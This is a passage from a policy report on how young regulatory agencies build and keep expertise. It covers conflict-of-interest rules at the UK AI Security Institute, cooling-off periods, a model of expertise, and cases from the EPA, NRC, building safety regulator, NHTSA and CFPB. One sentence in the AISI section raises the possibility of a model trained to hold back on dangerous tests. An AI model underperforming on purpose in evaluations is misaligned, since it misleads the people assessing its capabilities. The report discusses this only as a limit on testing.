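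The sale removed any concern that Hogarth might profit from AISI's treatment of Anthropic. But experts who accept a requirement to sell may be wealthier or more committed than average. US law reduces the loss by letting officials who must sell postpone the tax on their gains, though it doesn't compensate them for growth they miss after selling.

Recruits from AI companies may be unable to sell their shares before joining an agency, because their employer may be private and allow staff to sell only at certain times. A flat ban on owning shares at the time of appointment would exclude people who are willing to sell but can't yet. An agency could instead set a date for the sale and let these recruits start by working on other companies' models.

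### Recusal and the Clifford case

Recusal lets an agency keep someone who has a conflict of interest, but it depends on others trusting the arrangement. Matt Clifford was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk science and has no regulatory role. He had also written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

On 31 July 2026 officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. The science minister told MPs in a letter that the officials had assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed that Clifford could hold posts at both ARIA and Anthropic if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help it.

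Matt Clifford's new job at Anthropic became public on 2 September, while he was chair of ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the government two days later, and Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Times Higher Education, 2026) quotes him as saying he did not want the job to become a distraction. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) cites a Guardian report that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

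The safeguards may have been adequate on paper, and nobody has shown that ARIA favoured Anthropic. But officials had a month to publish the safeguards before the news broke and didn't, so MPs had to ask what they were. By then it looked as if the government had hoped to keep the arrangement quiet. Announcing the job and the safeguards together might not have saved the arrangement, but it would have let MPs judge the safeguards before that impression formed.

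Recusal also works less well at the top. A junior researcher can hand one company's file to a colleague, but a chair oversees everything, and ARIA funds work in a field where many decisions could affect Anthropic. When Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government began looking for a successor, ARIA had to promise not to enter any partnership with Anthropic in that period, so one person's conflict limited what the whole agency could do. A new body should probably require its head to have no continuing tie to a firm in its field, and use recusal only for staff whose work someone else can take over.

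### How much a cooling-off period costs

Some critics want much stricter rules than the present ones. Sheila Bair, who led one of the US bank regulators during the 2008 financial crisis, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. A bank examiner under such a ban would still have many possible employers, because the US has thousands of banks. But an AI evaluator who had tested the models of every leading developer could never work for any of them. Few young researchers would accept a government job on those terms.

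Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their payroll results to simulate milder changes to the US rule for senior officials:

| Change | Effect on leniency | Effect on the supply of recruits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the restriction from one year to two | Falls by 0.5% | Falls by 0.13% |
| Abolish the restriction | Rises by 1.7% | Rises by 0.2% |

These effects are small partly because officials can avoid the rule by staying below the salary threshold. The simulation also covers the whole federal workforce and models a restriction that still allows people to take the job. A rule that barred a machine learning researcher from working at any AI company for a year would be a much greater burden, since a year is a long time in that field and the lost pay could reach millions of dollars.

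An agency can pay departing staff during the waiting period before they join a firm it oversees. At AISI's top rate of £145,000 for staff below its senior leaders, a year's pay for ten researchers would cost £1.45 million before pensions, or about 2% of its £66 million yearly budget. AISI could afford this, but the payments would not make up for the industry pay the researchers missed, and they would still fall behind in their field. Six months' pay for only the few who had seen unreleased models or future test plans would cost far less and protect most of the information that goes out of date.

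The economists De Chiara and Schwarz offer another way to narrow the restriction. In their model, firms that hire former regulators publicly show that they reward leniency, which encourages the next official to be lenient. They find that making an official's freedom to leave depend on what the official reported is usually more efficient than banning such moves altogether. For example, an inspector who had reported a firm's violations could join it at once, while one who had cleared the firm would have to wait.

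Applied literally, a rule that makes inspectors eligible for industry jobs based on the faults they have found could tempt them to look for trivial ones. An agency could adapt the rule by having a second specialist review the recent decisions of anyone who accepts an offer from a regulated firm, and imposing a longer wait before the new job only if the review finds unexplained leniency. Most specialists could then leave freely.

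Any restriction should depend on a person's duties and access to information, because people in the United States have easily avoided restrictions based on salary. The agency should also tell candidates about the restriction before they join. A researcher who plans to spend two years in government can accept a six-month wait if they know about it in advance, but may warn former colleagues not to apply if they learn of it only when leaving.

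## Building expertise inside the agency and testing whether it is there

A skilled recruit still has to learn how to regulate. A structural engineer who joins from a design firm can check a calculation on the first day, but does not yet know how much evidence the law requires or what the agency decided in similar cases. Some recruits leave for industry, so the agency also has to retain what they learned.

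### Training, promotion and records

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission trains its inspectors partly on replicas of reactor control rooms at a centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Practising a simulated loss of cooling water helps them learn which alarms matter at a real plant. Recruits must also pass an oral examination by a board of experienced colleagues before they can inspect alone, which helps the agency identify anyone who completed the courses without learning much.

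Promotion can undo this work. In many public bodies, staff can earn more only by managing people, so the best toxicologist eventually spends her days on budgets and appraisals. A specialist career ladder lets her reach a senior grade while still doing toxicology. US federal agencies can create such posts for senior scientists, but the FAA often failed to fill its national specialist posts.

Records matter most when somebody leaves, because a successor can learn very little from a file that contains only the decision. The file should also include the reasons for accepting a doubtful test result and any concerns the inspector decided not to pursue. Writing this down takes time that a busy agency would rather spend on the next case.

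### When an official has reason to learn

An agency can offer training, but its staff decide how much effort to put into mastering the work. Gailmard and Patty (2007) model that decision in *Slackers and Zealots* and conclude that, in their model, officials become experts only if they care about policy and expect enough discretion to use what they know.

The model has a legislature and one official, and covers two periods. Some officials, the "zealots", care about policy results. The rest, the "slackers", care only about material rewards. The legislature cannot tell which type it has hired. Events unfold in this order:

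1. The legislature sets the official's discretion, meaning how far the official may adjust policy.
2. The official decides whether to bear the cost of becoming an expert.
3. Outside conditions shift the result that any given policy will have. Only an expert can see the size of the shift before acting.
4. The official chooses a policy within the permitted range.
5. The official leaves for a better-paid job or tries to stay. Someone who tries to stay succeeds with probability p, which represents job security.
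6. In the second period the legislature sets discretion again, this time knowing whether the official is an expert.

Slackers never learn, because expertise brings them no extra pay. Whether zealots learn depends on the numbers. Suppose a legislature wants pollution rules set at 0 on a scale of strictness, while a zealot at the agency wants 3. If nobody adjusts the policy, the result will be −9, 0 or 9, each equally likely. The legislature may let the official correct this by up to 9 points in either direction. An expert knows which correction to make, but a zealot without expertise can only add 3 every time, without knowing what the result will be.

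| Situation | Average distance from the zealot's aim | Average distance from the legislature's aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No discretion | 7 | 6 |
| Discretion without expertise | 6 | 7 |
| Discretion with expertise | 1 | 2 |

Expertise makes a difference only if the zealot has discretion. In that case, becoming an expert gains the zealot 5 points in the first period. If learning takes away 7.5 points, the first-period gain doesn't make up for it, so the decision depends on the second period.

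If the expert stays, the result will again be 1 point from her aim. If she leaves, her successor may be a slacker. Suppose 30% of officials are zealots who will learn the job. The average distance under a successor is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.5, so staying gains her 3.5 points. She also gives up better pay outside, worth 0.5. She will therefore learn if:

5 + p × (3.5 − 0.5) > 7.5

With a 90% chance of keeping her job, the left side is 7.7, so she learns. With a 50% chance, it is 6.5, so she doesn't. In the second case, the legislature has no reason to give her discretion, because an official with discretion but no expertise makes its results worse.

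Pay also matters. If the outside job were worth 1 point more instead of 0.5, the left side would fall to 7.25, and even the secure official would not invest in expertise. Less obviously, hiring more zealots can reduce expertise. If 60% of officials were zealots, she could leave the job to a successor who would probably do it well, and the left side would be 6.35.

The legislature also gives up some control over policy to get expertise. The expert's results are on average 2 points from the legislature's aim, because she uses some of her discretion to make policy stricter. Gailmard and Patty argue that such a legislature can have either "politicized competence" or no competence, since nobody neutral has a reason to acquire expertise.

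That conclusion depends on three assumptions. Officials receive no bonuses for expertise, the legislature cannot punish them for bad results, and at least part of their expertise loses its value outside government. The last assumption is realistic for knowledge of an agency's procedures and past cases. It fits machine learning less well, because companies pay highly for that skill and a slacker would have good reason to acquire it.

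The official in the model also has no manager, colleagues or laboratory. At a real agency, managers decide how much discretion a specialist has from day to day. If they regularly overrule their engineers, as senior FAA managers overruled theirs on the 737 MAX's rudder cable, the engineers have less reason to study the next design closely. Managers can also reduce the effort of learning, which is fixed in the model. If good training cut it from 7.5 to 6 points, the official in the example would learn even with a 50% chance of keeping her job.

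### The EPA's laboratories and its reviewers

A regulator with a laboratory can take its own measurements instead of accepting a firm's figures. The EPA inherited several laboratories with the units transferred to it, and grouped much of its research in centres in cities such as Cincinnati, Ohio, and Corvallis, Oregon. It also tests vehicle emissions at a laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

Owning a laboratory does not guarantee that staff will run the right test. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars on the road and found the discrepancy in 2014, when the EPA was more than 40 years old. The agency's engineers had not discovered the problem themselves, but they had the expertise to test the cars and challenge the company's explanations, and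 Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015.

The EPA created a Science Advisory Board of outside scientists in 1974, its fourth year, to review its technical work, and Congress gave the board a legal basis in 1978. The board can recognise weak arguments in the work of the agency's scientists, but it cannot do their research and relies on managers to act on its criticisms.

In 1991 the EPA's administrator, William Reilly, asked four outside scientists to judge the quality of the agency's science. Their 1992 report is evidence about an agency well past its first decade, but many of its laboratories and habits dated from the early years. They found the science "of uneven quality", in words that the National Research Council later quoted. According to Reason's *Blinded by Pseudoscience*, a hostile account in a libertarian magazine, the panel also found that:

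- the agency did not put all its research through peer review or other quality checks;
- both insiders and the public believed that it adjusted its science to fit its policies;
- its assessments of human health risks relied too heavily on animal tests.

Reilly asked Congress to raise the research budget by 50%. Reason called this "throwing good money after bad". The objection has some merit, because more money would not by itself have made managers send every study to reviewers. But the research was uneven in quality, so some of it was good, and peer review also requires staff time.

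The National Research Council's *Strengthening Science at the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, published in 2000, describes criticism of the agency's science over its 30 years from Congress, courts, auditors and the EPA's own advisory board. The report came from an outside committee, two of whose members had also served on the 1992 panel, so its agreement with that panel was not fully independent. The committee proposed a new deputy administrator for science and technology, but Congress never created the post. The proposal addressed a problem that more laboratories could not solve, since good research helps only if someone senior enough insists on using it.

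### Inspectors who work at the plant

At first, the NRC sent inspectors to nuclear plants from regional offices, and between visits the inspectors relied largely on the operator's paperwork. In 1978, three years after opening, the agency began stationing resident inspectors, who work full time at one site. Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had none when its reactor accident began in March 1979, and the first NRC inspectors had to drive there from their office near Philadelphia. The agency then extended the programme to every operating site and now normally has at least two residents at each.

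Resident inspectors walk through the plant, read the control room logs, watch safety tests and attend the operator's planning meetings. They learn how the plant looks and sounds on an ordinary day, which makes an unusual reading easier to notice. When something falls outside their field, they call in a specialist from the regional office. Operators must give the inspectors an office and immediate access to the site, so this contact does not depend on goodwill.

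Inspectors who work beside the same people for years risk cultural capture. The NRC limits this risk by moving resident inspectors to another site, normally after no more than seven years. The agency loses some knowledge of the plant with each move, though good handover notes can save part of it.

A resident can also see the signs of a problem without recognising it. In 2002, when the NRC was 27 years old, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Inspectors had known that rust and acid deposits were clogging filters nearby, but nobody at the NRC had connected them with a hole in the lid. Inspectors learned of the deposits through daily contact with the plant, but they also needed a corrosion specialist to interpret them.

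### How AISI keeps in contact with new models

AISI keeps up with the technology by testing models, if possible before companies release them. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective, citing dozens of vulnerabilities found in these tests. The figure comes from the annual report of AISI's own parent department and does not distinguish serious flaws from trivial ones, but it suggests that the testers find flaws that companies have not fixed.

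AISI's engineers also wrote their own testing software, called Inspect, and published the code. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model and a method of scoring the answers. The software logs each run, so a new employee can repeat a colleague's test on the next model and see what has changed. These logs are especially useful to an institute whose researchers may stay only a few years.

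Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, use Inspect. Outside users can find errors that AISI has missed, and a recruit who already knows the software can start work sooner. AISI can publish the software without publishing its test questions, which a company could use to train its next model.

AISI's access to models is much less secure than its software. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that in September 2026 Anthropic for the first time released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute. Later that month the White House wanted US agencies to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI did, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph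 story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

A gap of 17 days did little lasting damage to the testers' skills. A longer one would have, because people who test only released models soon know less about the newest systems than the developers do. In November 2026, MPs on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in British AI law (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). They also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

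AISI also cannot make a company explain how it trained a model. Without that information, testers may be unable to tell whether a model fails a dangerous task because it lacks the knowledge or because it was trained to hold back. They may also not know whether it was trained on similar questions. AISI's staff can therefore be excellent at testing and still understand a model less well than the people who built it.

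### A queue that revealed a shortage

The Building Safety Regulator (BSR) oversees homes, hospitals and care homes in England that are in buildings at least seven storeys or 18 metres tall. Parliament created it after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people. Since October 2023, developers have needed the BSR's approval at "gateway 2", before they start building, and again at "gateway 3", before anyone moves in. The law gives the BSR 12 weeks to decide on a new building at gateway 2, and eight weeks for work on an existing one.

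The BSR planned to draw most of the experts it needed from other organisations rather than employ them. For each application, a BSR staff member called a regulatory lead assembled a team from three or four organisations, such as the local council and the fire service. This was meant to keep the decision independent and give local inspectors experience of the new rules. In September 2025, two BSR officials told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that assembling a team took six weeks (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). That used up half the legal time limit for a new-building application before anyone looked at the design.

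The founders had also made hundreds of assumptions about the workload, and many were wrong. More applications arrived than they expected, each took longer, and fewer complied with the rules. Then, in early 2024, two organisations stopped supervising building projects. About 50 projects passed to the BSR by law, some almost finished, but it received none of the earlier inspectors' records. Staff had to assess these buildings from the beginning, which took them away from new applications.

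In summer 2024 the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) decided to recruit many more people. Hiring took six months, and the recruits' work took another three to affect output, which rose from about 50 decisions a month to 209 in August 2025. That month the BSR also set up an Innovation Unit, which brought inspectors and engineers into one team and let them phone a building's designers with questions. The unit aimed to decide applications in 13 weeks, a week over the legal limit.

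Median approval times for new buildings fell from 43 weeks to 22 in the unit's first year, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026). The table compares the legal limits with later figures from the Building Safety Regulator (2026) and its *Building control approval application data* (2026).

| Type of work | Legal limit | Median, April to June 2026 | Median, 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 |
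| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks for a new building | 22 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Repairs to unsafe outer walls | 8 weeks | 35 weeks | 32 weeks |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 28 weeks | 30 weeks |

Decisions on new buildings, where the BSR first brought specialists together, sped up most. Decisions on refurbishment, which had no such unit, got slightly slower. This supports the case for in-house teams, but the regulator was also hiring and applicants were learning what it wanted, which may also have helped. Its own data show that well-prepared applications move about 50% faster than poor ones. In 2025 the trade magazine Building had reported in *Evidence being heard by a House of Lords inquiry exposes fundamental flaws* that everyone it spoke to thought the reforms were "barely scratching the surface". That was too pessimistic for new buildings, although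 the regulator was still missing its legal deadline by eight weeks.

Part of the shortage lay outside the agency. Peers found that England's building inspectors were an ageing workforce struggling to meet demand, according to The Construction Index's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee*. An agency that hires from this workforce takes inspectors away from local councils. A minister told the Lords that the government had set aside £16.5 million to recruit and train more inspectors (Hansard, *Gateway 3 New-build Applications*, 2025).

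### What a queue can hide

The BSR had 1,505 live gateway 2 applications at the end of June 2026 and 1,687 on 1 November, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026). Some of this 12% growth came from developers who rushed to apply before a new levy took effect on 1 October, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the staff shortage got worse. Applications for new higher-risk buildings rose from 17 in July to 64 in September, then fell to six in October. Small jobs also add to the queue. Peers complained that specialist teams were spending time on bathroom renovations in tall buildings, a problem that a rule change could solve without the BSR hiring more engineers.

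The median time can mislead in the opposite direction. It counts only finished cases, so it rises when staff clear old ones. The median for outer-wall repairs was still 32 weeks in November, but newer applications were taking 22 to 26 weeks.

An agency can also shorten its queue without learning anything, by approving whatever arrives or turning applications away. Philip White, the BSR's former head, told peers that it could have rejected many applications far sooner. The BSR's published approval rate for new buildings between April and June 2026 was 89%, or 33 of 37 decisions. That rate omits 17 applications that the BSR had declared invalid or developers had withdrawn, and including them lowers it to 61%. Turning away incomplete applications may be right, but an outsider should look at both figures.

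### Other tests of expertise

The ratio of specialists to workload depends on how the agency counts people. In June 2026 the BSR listed 493 outside specialists who had worked on its applications, or about one for every three live cases. Only 220 of them worked on applications in the week of 22 June, or about one for every seven live cases. Neither ratio measures skill, which worried the FAA's reviewers in 1980 more than the number of engineers did.

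Problems that the firm missed are better evidence of expertise, because finding them takes knowledge that the firm did not apply. BSR staff and the London Fire Brigade visited one building that its owner thought was ready for occupation and found many fire safety failings. But the number of such findings also depends on how many faults there are. When the regulator began reviewing fire safety at the planning stage in 2021, it objected to or commented on about 57% of proposals, compared with about 17% by 2025. Officials believe the figure fell because developers learned to plan for fire safety earlier, but tired or lenient reviewers would produce the same fall.

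An agency can tell these explanations apart by giving its reviewers a few old applications with known faults, mixed in with the new ones. If the reviewers still catch the faults, the industry has probably improved.

When a decision survives a court case or an outside review, that suggests the agency's experts did sound work, but few decisions face either test. The National Research Council repeated a point from the 1992 panel, that the EPA's scientific performance attracts close attention mainly when someone questions the basis for a decision. Companies have little reason to challenge a rule that is too weak, so strict rules are overrepresented among the decisions reviewed. Judges also look mostly at whether an agency followed the law and explained itself, and a well-written explanation can hide a mediocre analysis. Sending a random sample of decisions, including uncontested ones, to outside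 specialists would be more informative.

Vacancies and time to hire are the easiest figures to collect but probably the weakest test of expertise. They show whether the agency is filling the posts it has created, but not whether it needs others that nobody has thought of.

### The skill that nobody had advertised for

In 2010, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was 40 years old, and its technical expertise was in doubt. Drivers had reported that Toyota cars accelerated without warning, and some suspected the electronic system that connects the pedal to the engine. NHTSA had earlier attributed the problem to floor mats that trapped the pedal and to pedals that stuck. Congressional investigators then reported that NHTSA officials had told them the agency employed no electrical or software engineers. The Transportation Department replied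 that the agency had some electrical engineers, but few people believed they could determine whether the electronics were at fault.

NHTSA asked NASA engineers to investigate. Over ten months they examined the circuits and more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous incidents, but said this did not prove such a fault impossible. Two years later, a software expert persuaded an Oklahoma jury that defects in the code had contributed to a fatal crash.

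NASA's work broadly supported NHTSA's original conclusion, so the missing skill may not have led to a wrong decision, but it left the agency unable to defend one that was probably right. Carmakers had been adding software to cars for decades, and an agency that compared its staff list with the parts of a new car every few years would have noticed the gap before a crisis. Asking NASA for help was sensible in an emergency, though a regulator of a less famous product might not find such a willing helper.

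### A checklist for a young agency

- Tell specialists which decisions are theirs, and have managers give written reasons when they overrule them. Gailmard and Patty's official learns nothing without discretion.
- Offer promotion to people who remain specialists, and check that the senior posts have people in them. The FAA left many of its national specialist posts empty.
- Put a senior scientist where decisions are made, and send all research to reviewers. The EPA's outside panel found that much depended on which study one read.
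- Secure regular access to the technology by law. NRC residents have it, while AISI lost some of its access for 17 days.
- Rotate inspectors, and give them a specialist to call. Staff at Davis-Besse saw the deposits and missed the hole.
- Save tests and reasons in a form that a successor can use. Inspect's logs do this, whereas the BSR received 50 building projects with no records.
- Time each stage of a decision separately. The BSR's six-week wait for a team would have been hard to find in an overall median.
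- Compare the skills on the staff list with the product every two or three years. NHTSA's vacancy figures could not have told it that cars now ran on software.

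## Keeping specialists through budget cuts and changes of government

Every agency loses some expertise each year as people retire, move away or take better jobs, and it can plan for this by hiring replacements early. It has much less control over what happens when a new government wants to shrink it or a single budget vote halves its funding.

### The arithmetic of turnover

The attrition rate is the share of staff who leave in a year. If an agency counts its staff every 1 January, and the year's recruits arrive just before the next count, then:

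next year's staff = (1 − attrition rate) × this year's staff + hires

An agency with 100 specialists and 20% attrition keeps 80 of them, so it needs 20 hires to get back to 100. If it hires the same number every year, its staff eventually settles at the level where hires exactly replace leavers. At that point attrition rate × staff = hires, which gives:

settled staff = hires ÷ attrition rate

The attrition rate also determines how long people stay. If 20% leave each year, then of 100 recruits, all 100 work the first year, 80 the second, 64 the third, and so on, for a total of 500 years of work, or an average of five years each. The average stay is about one divided by the attrition rate. The SEC's rate was 13.83% before pay parity and 7.5% after, which would mean average stays of about seven years and 13 years.

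If attrition at the same agency rises to 35% and it still hires only 20 people a year, its staff falls from 100 to 85, then 75, then 69, and eventually settles at 57. To stay at 100, it has to hire 35 people a year.

A recruit who spends the first year learning adds little to the agency's capacity, so the last column of the table excludes first-year staff.

| Situation | Hires a year | Settled staff | Average stay | Staff past their first year |
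| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% attrition | 20 | 100 | 5 years | 80 |
| 35% attrition, same hiring | 20 | 57 | 2.9 years | 37 |
| 35% attrition, more hiring | 35 | 100 | 2.9 years | 65 |

The third agency has as many staff as the first but 15 fewer people who can work alone. Each recruit gives it about 1.9 years of independent work instead of four. Its experienced staff also have to train 35 newcomers a year instead of 20, which leaves them less time for their own cases. Hiring can therefore replace lost headcount more easily than lost experience. A year may also be too little time to allow for learning, since the SEC thought its recruits were at most half as productive as they should be after a year.

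The equation applies the same attrition rate to all staff. In a real agency, half the staff might leave at 5% a year and the other half at 35%, which also averages 20%. If the second half are the machine learning researchers, the average won't show how quickly they are leaving, so an agency should calculate attrition separately for each scarce skill.

### Ordinary departures at the AI Security Institute

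Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2023, started work there in April 2024 and became its chief scientist. About two years later he announced he was leaving. In *Reflections on AISI*, he gives family reasons for moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he plans to start a non-profit for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

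He calls AISI his favourite job so far and explains what kept him interested. He had expected to give up technical research to advise the government, because AI companies had better access to models and computing power. He later decided this was "a bad take". Some work, such as experiments that need full access to the newest model, is easiest inside a company, but he came to think that company safety teams explore a fairly narrow range of ideas and that outsiders could try others.

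He also valued having influence. In his first few days he helped word the Seoul commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. His job grew too. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end he spent 80% of it advising research teams across the institute. He found that government procedures got in the way less over time, because good results persuaded officials to allow more freedom.

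Irving was also using the essay to recruit his successor, so he had a reason to describe the job warmly. Still, nothing in his account suggests that a higher salary would have kept him in London.

Jade Leung stepped back as the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the change to personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time visiting fellowship at Stanford University. Much of the institute's senior team was changing at about the same time, since it also had an interim director, Adam Beaumont.

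Irving and Leung were only two of about 90 technical staff at AISI, but they helped to attract the others. If early recruits came partly to work with them, some may now consider leaving too. AISI has reduced the loss by keeping Irving as an adviser and Leung on its board. They can still explain why the institute made a particular choice in 2024, but an adviser cannot run a research team.

If technical staff join government for a "tour of duty" averaging two and a half years, about 40% leave each year, and an institute with 90 of them must hire 36 a year to maintain that number. AISI may keep people longer, but an agency that advertises short stays should budget for continuous recruitment and should not treat each departure as a failure.

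### How a political shock differs

During a hiring freeze, an agency of 100 people with 20% annual attrition shrinks to 80 after one year and 64 after two, even without layoffs. At 35% attrition, it shrinks to 65 and then 42. A freeze therefore does the most damage to agencies that rely on short stays. People with the best outside offers also tend to leave first, regardless of whom the agency most needs to keep.

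An agency can take years to recover from a mass layoff. Suppose an agency has 100 specialists, loses 20% of its specialists each year and hires 20 new ones. If it lays off 40 and then resumes hiring 20 a year, it will have 68 after one year, 74 after two and about 80 after three, because each year closes only a fifth of the remaining gap. The agency can recover faster by hiring more than before, but then a larger share of its staff will be learning.

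Political conflict can also make staff who are not dismissed more likely to leave. In Gailmard and Patty's model of expertise, an official who expects to lose her post has less reason to learn the work. Candidates may apply elsewhere for the same reason. The number of dismissals does not capture any of these effects.

### The EPA after its first ten years

The EPA turned ten in December 1980, seven weeks before President Reagan took office with a promise to reduce regulation. His first administrator, Anne Gorsuch, arrived in May 1981 and wanted a smaller agency that left more to the states. The EPA's own tables give the results:

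| Fiscal year | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Total budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | 13,078 | $4.67 billion |
| 1981 | 12,667 | $3.03 billion |
| 1982 | 11,402 | $3.68 billion |
| 1983 | 10,832 | $3.69 billion |
| 1984 | 11,420 | $4.07 billion |
| 1985 | 12,410 | $4.35 billion |
| 1987 | 13,442 | |

The EPA's budget fell by 21% between 1980 and 1983, before allowing for inflation. Much of the budget was grants for sewage works that the EPA only passed on to cities, so staff numbers are a better guide to its capacity. The number of staff fell by 17% in three years, or about 6% a year. An agency can shrink that fast mainly by not replacing people who leave, though the EPA also cut some posts.

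Gorsuch's opponents in Congress used their investigative powers to ask for files on the Superfund programme, which cleans up toxic waste sites. She withheld them on President Reagan's instructions, and the House of Representatives held her in contempt in December 1982. She resigned in March 1983. Reagan then brought back William Ruckelshaus, the Republican who had run the EPA when it opened and whom many of the staff trusted.

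The EPA's staff total did not pass its 1980 level until 1987, four years after Ruckelshaus returned. Enforcement recovered sooner. The number of civil cases the agency sent to the Justice Department roughly halved between 1980 and 1982 but was above the 1980 figure again by 1984. The agency still had most of its experienced people, and the pollution laws had not changed, so Ruckelshaus could rebuild enforcement within a year, which would have been very hard with new recruits alone.

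The EPA's second big contraction came when the agency was 54 years old. In July 2025, it announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which had about 1,500 staff, and create a smaller science office close to the administrator. Together with voluntary departures and other cuts, this was to reduce the agency's staff by 23%, from 16,155 in January 2025 to 12,448, which is below the 1980 level.

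The EPA presented the change as a way to bring science closer to its regulatory work and save money. The argument has some merit, because reviewers had complained since the 1970s that the research office did not coordinate well with the rest of the agency. Officials may use a scientist's results more often if she moves to the air or water office. But she may also spend her time on that office's next deadline, leaving no one to study problems that don't have deadlines yet.

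An agency takes longer to recover from closing an office than from shrinking one. The research teams Ruckelshaus inherited in 1983 were too small, but he could add people to them. If a laboratory group has broken up, a later administrator with the same hiring budget has to find a new leader, rebuild the equipment and wait for the first results before new staff can achieve much.

### The CFPB from a hiring freeze to attempted layoffs

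The CFPB had its first political shock in its seventh year. Mick Mulvaney, who had supported abolishing the bureau as a congressman, became its acting director in November 2017 and froze hiring on his first working day. The freeze lasted until 2019. Headcount fell by roughly a tenth, without mass layoffs, and later recovered.

In January 2018 Mulvaney also asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the next quarter and ran the bureau on its reserves. The bureau's founders had put its funding outside the yearly budget so that a hostile Congress could not withhold it, but this arrangement gave less protection against a director who did not want the money.

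A far more serious attempt began in February 2025, when the bureau was 13 years old and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became its acting director. His first plan for dismissals covered 88% of employees, according to a GAO figure reported by Payments Dive. A union of federal employees and other groups sued, arguing that the executive could not dismantle a body that Congress had created. In March, Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the mass dismissals with a preliminary injunction.

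A three-judge appeals panel ruled for the government, two to one, in August 2025. The full appeals court then set that decision aside and scheduled a new hearing for February 2026, according to GAO's *CFPB Reorganization Efforts*. While the court was considering the case, the bureau wrote a smaller plan. *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (Gradler, 2026) relies on the director's legal power to "fix the number of" employees. A director can cite this clause, which let the founding director hire freely, as authority to dismiss almost everyone.

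Published descriptions of the second plan seem to disagree about its size. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) puts the proposed cut at 67% of the workforce, or the equivalent of 1,152 full-time employees. Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* (2026) describes it as about half of the remaining staff. Both can be right:

1. If 1,152 posts are 67% of the total, the total was about 1,720, and 570 would remain.
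2. By July 2026, 679 people had already left through retirement and voluntary departures, so about 1,040 were still there.
3. Going from 1,040 to 570 means losing 45% of them.

In June 2026 the appeals court refused to let the government carry out this plan at once and sent it to Judge Jackson for review (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). The court did not decide the main question of how far a president may shrink the bureau without Congress (Consumer Finance Monitor, *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court*, 2026).

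After President Trump nominated Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive and former deputy director of the bureau, to lead it, both sides asked the court to pause the argument over the layoff plan. Their proposed order, filed with the *Joint Status Report and Motion for Partial Stay* (2026), would suspend it until 60 days after the Senate confirms Johnson, or until 3 January 2027 if the Senate has not confirmed him by then. Judge Jackson granted the request on 10 July but set a different timetable for reporting back to her. The injunction stays in force during the pause.

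A Senate committee approved Johnson 13 to 11 in September, with every Democrat opposed (Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026)). He had told senators that he had an "open mind" about how many people the bureau needs (Law360's *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*). On 1 December, GAO still described the layoff plan as under litigation.

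The injunction has so far prevented mass layoffs, but 679 employees, almost 40% of the staff, still left in 18 months. If the bureau hired hardly anyone in that time, its attrition was about 28% a year, which implies an average stay of three and a half years. The administration also cut benefits, closed the regional offices and planned to move everyone to Washington. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU jointly seek and obtain stay of litigation* (2026) likens the relocation order to an indirect layoff, because employees of the closed offices would have to move. The bureau has since put the order on hold until a confirmed director can review it.

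Many of those who remain have little of their old work to do. GAO found that the bureau closed 83% of its examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It has opened one enforcement case under its new priorities, whereas it used to open between eight and 56 a year. The bureau told GAO that the changes reduce the burden on firms and respect the limits of its authority. A government may legitimately prefer less enforcement, which requires fewer examiners. But examiners who have stopped examining banks will fall behind the industry even if the courts never allow their dismissal, and the next director will find it harder to restart the work than Ruckelshaus did at the EPA.

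### The US testing centre moves closer to the White House

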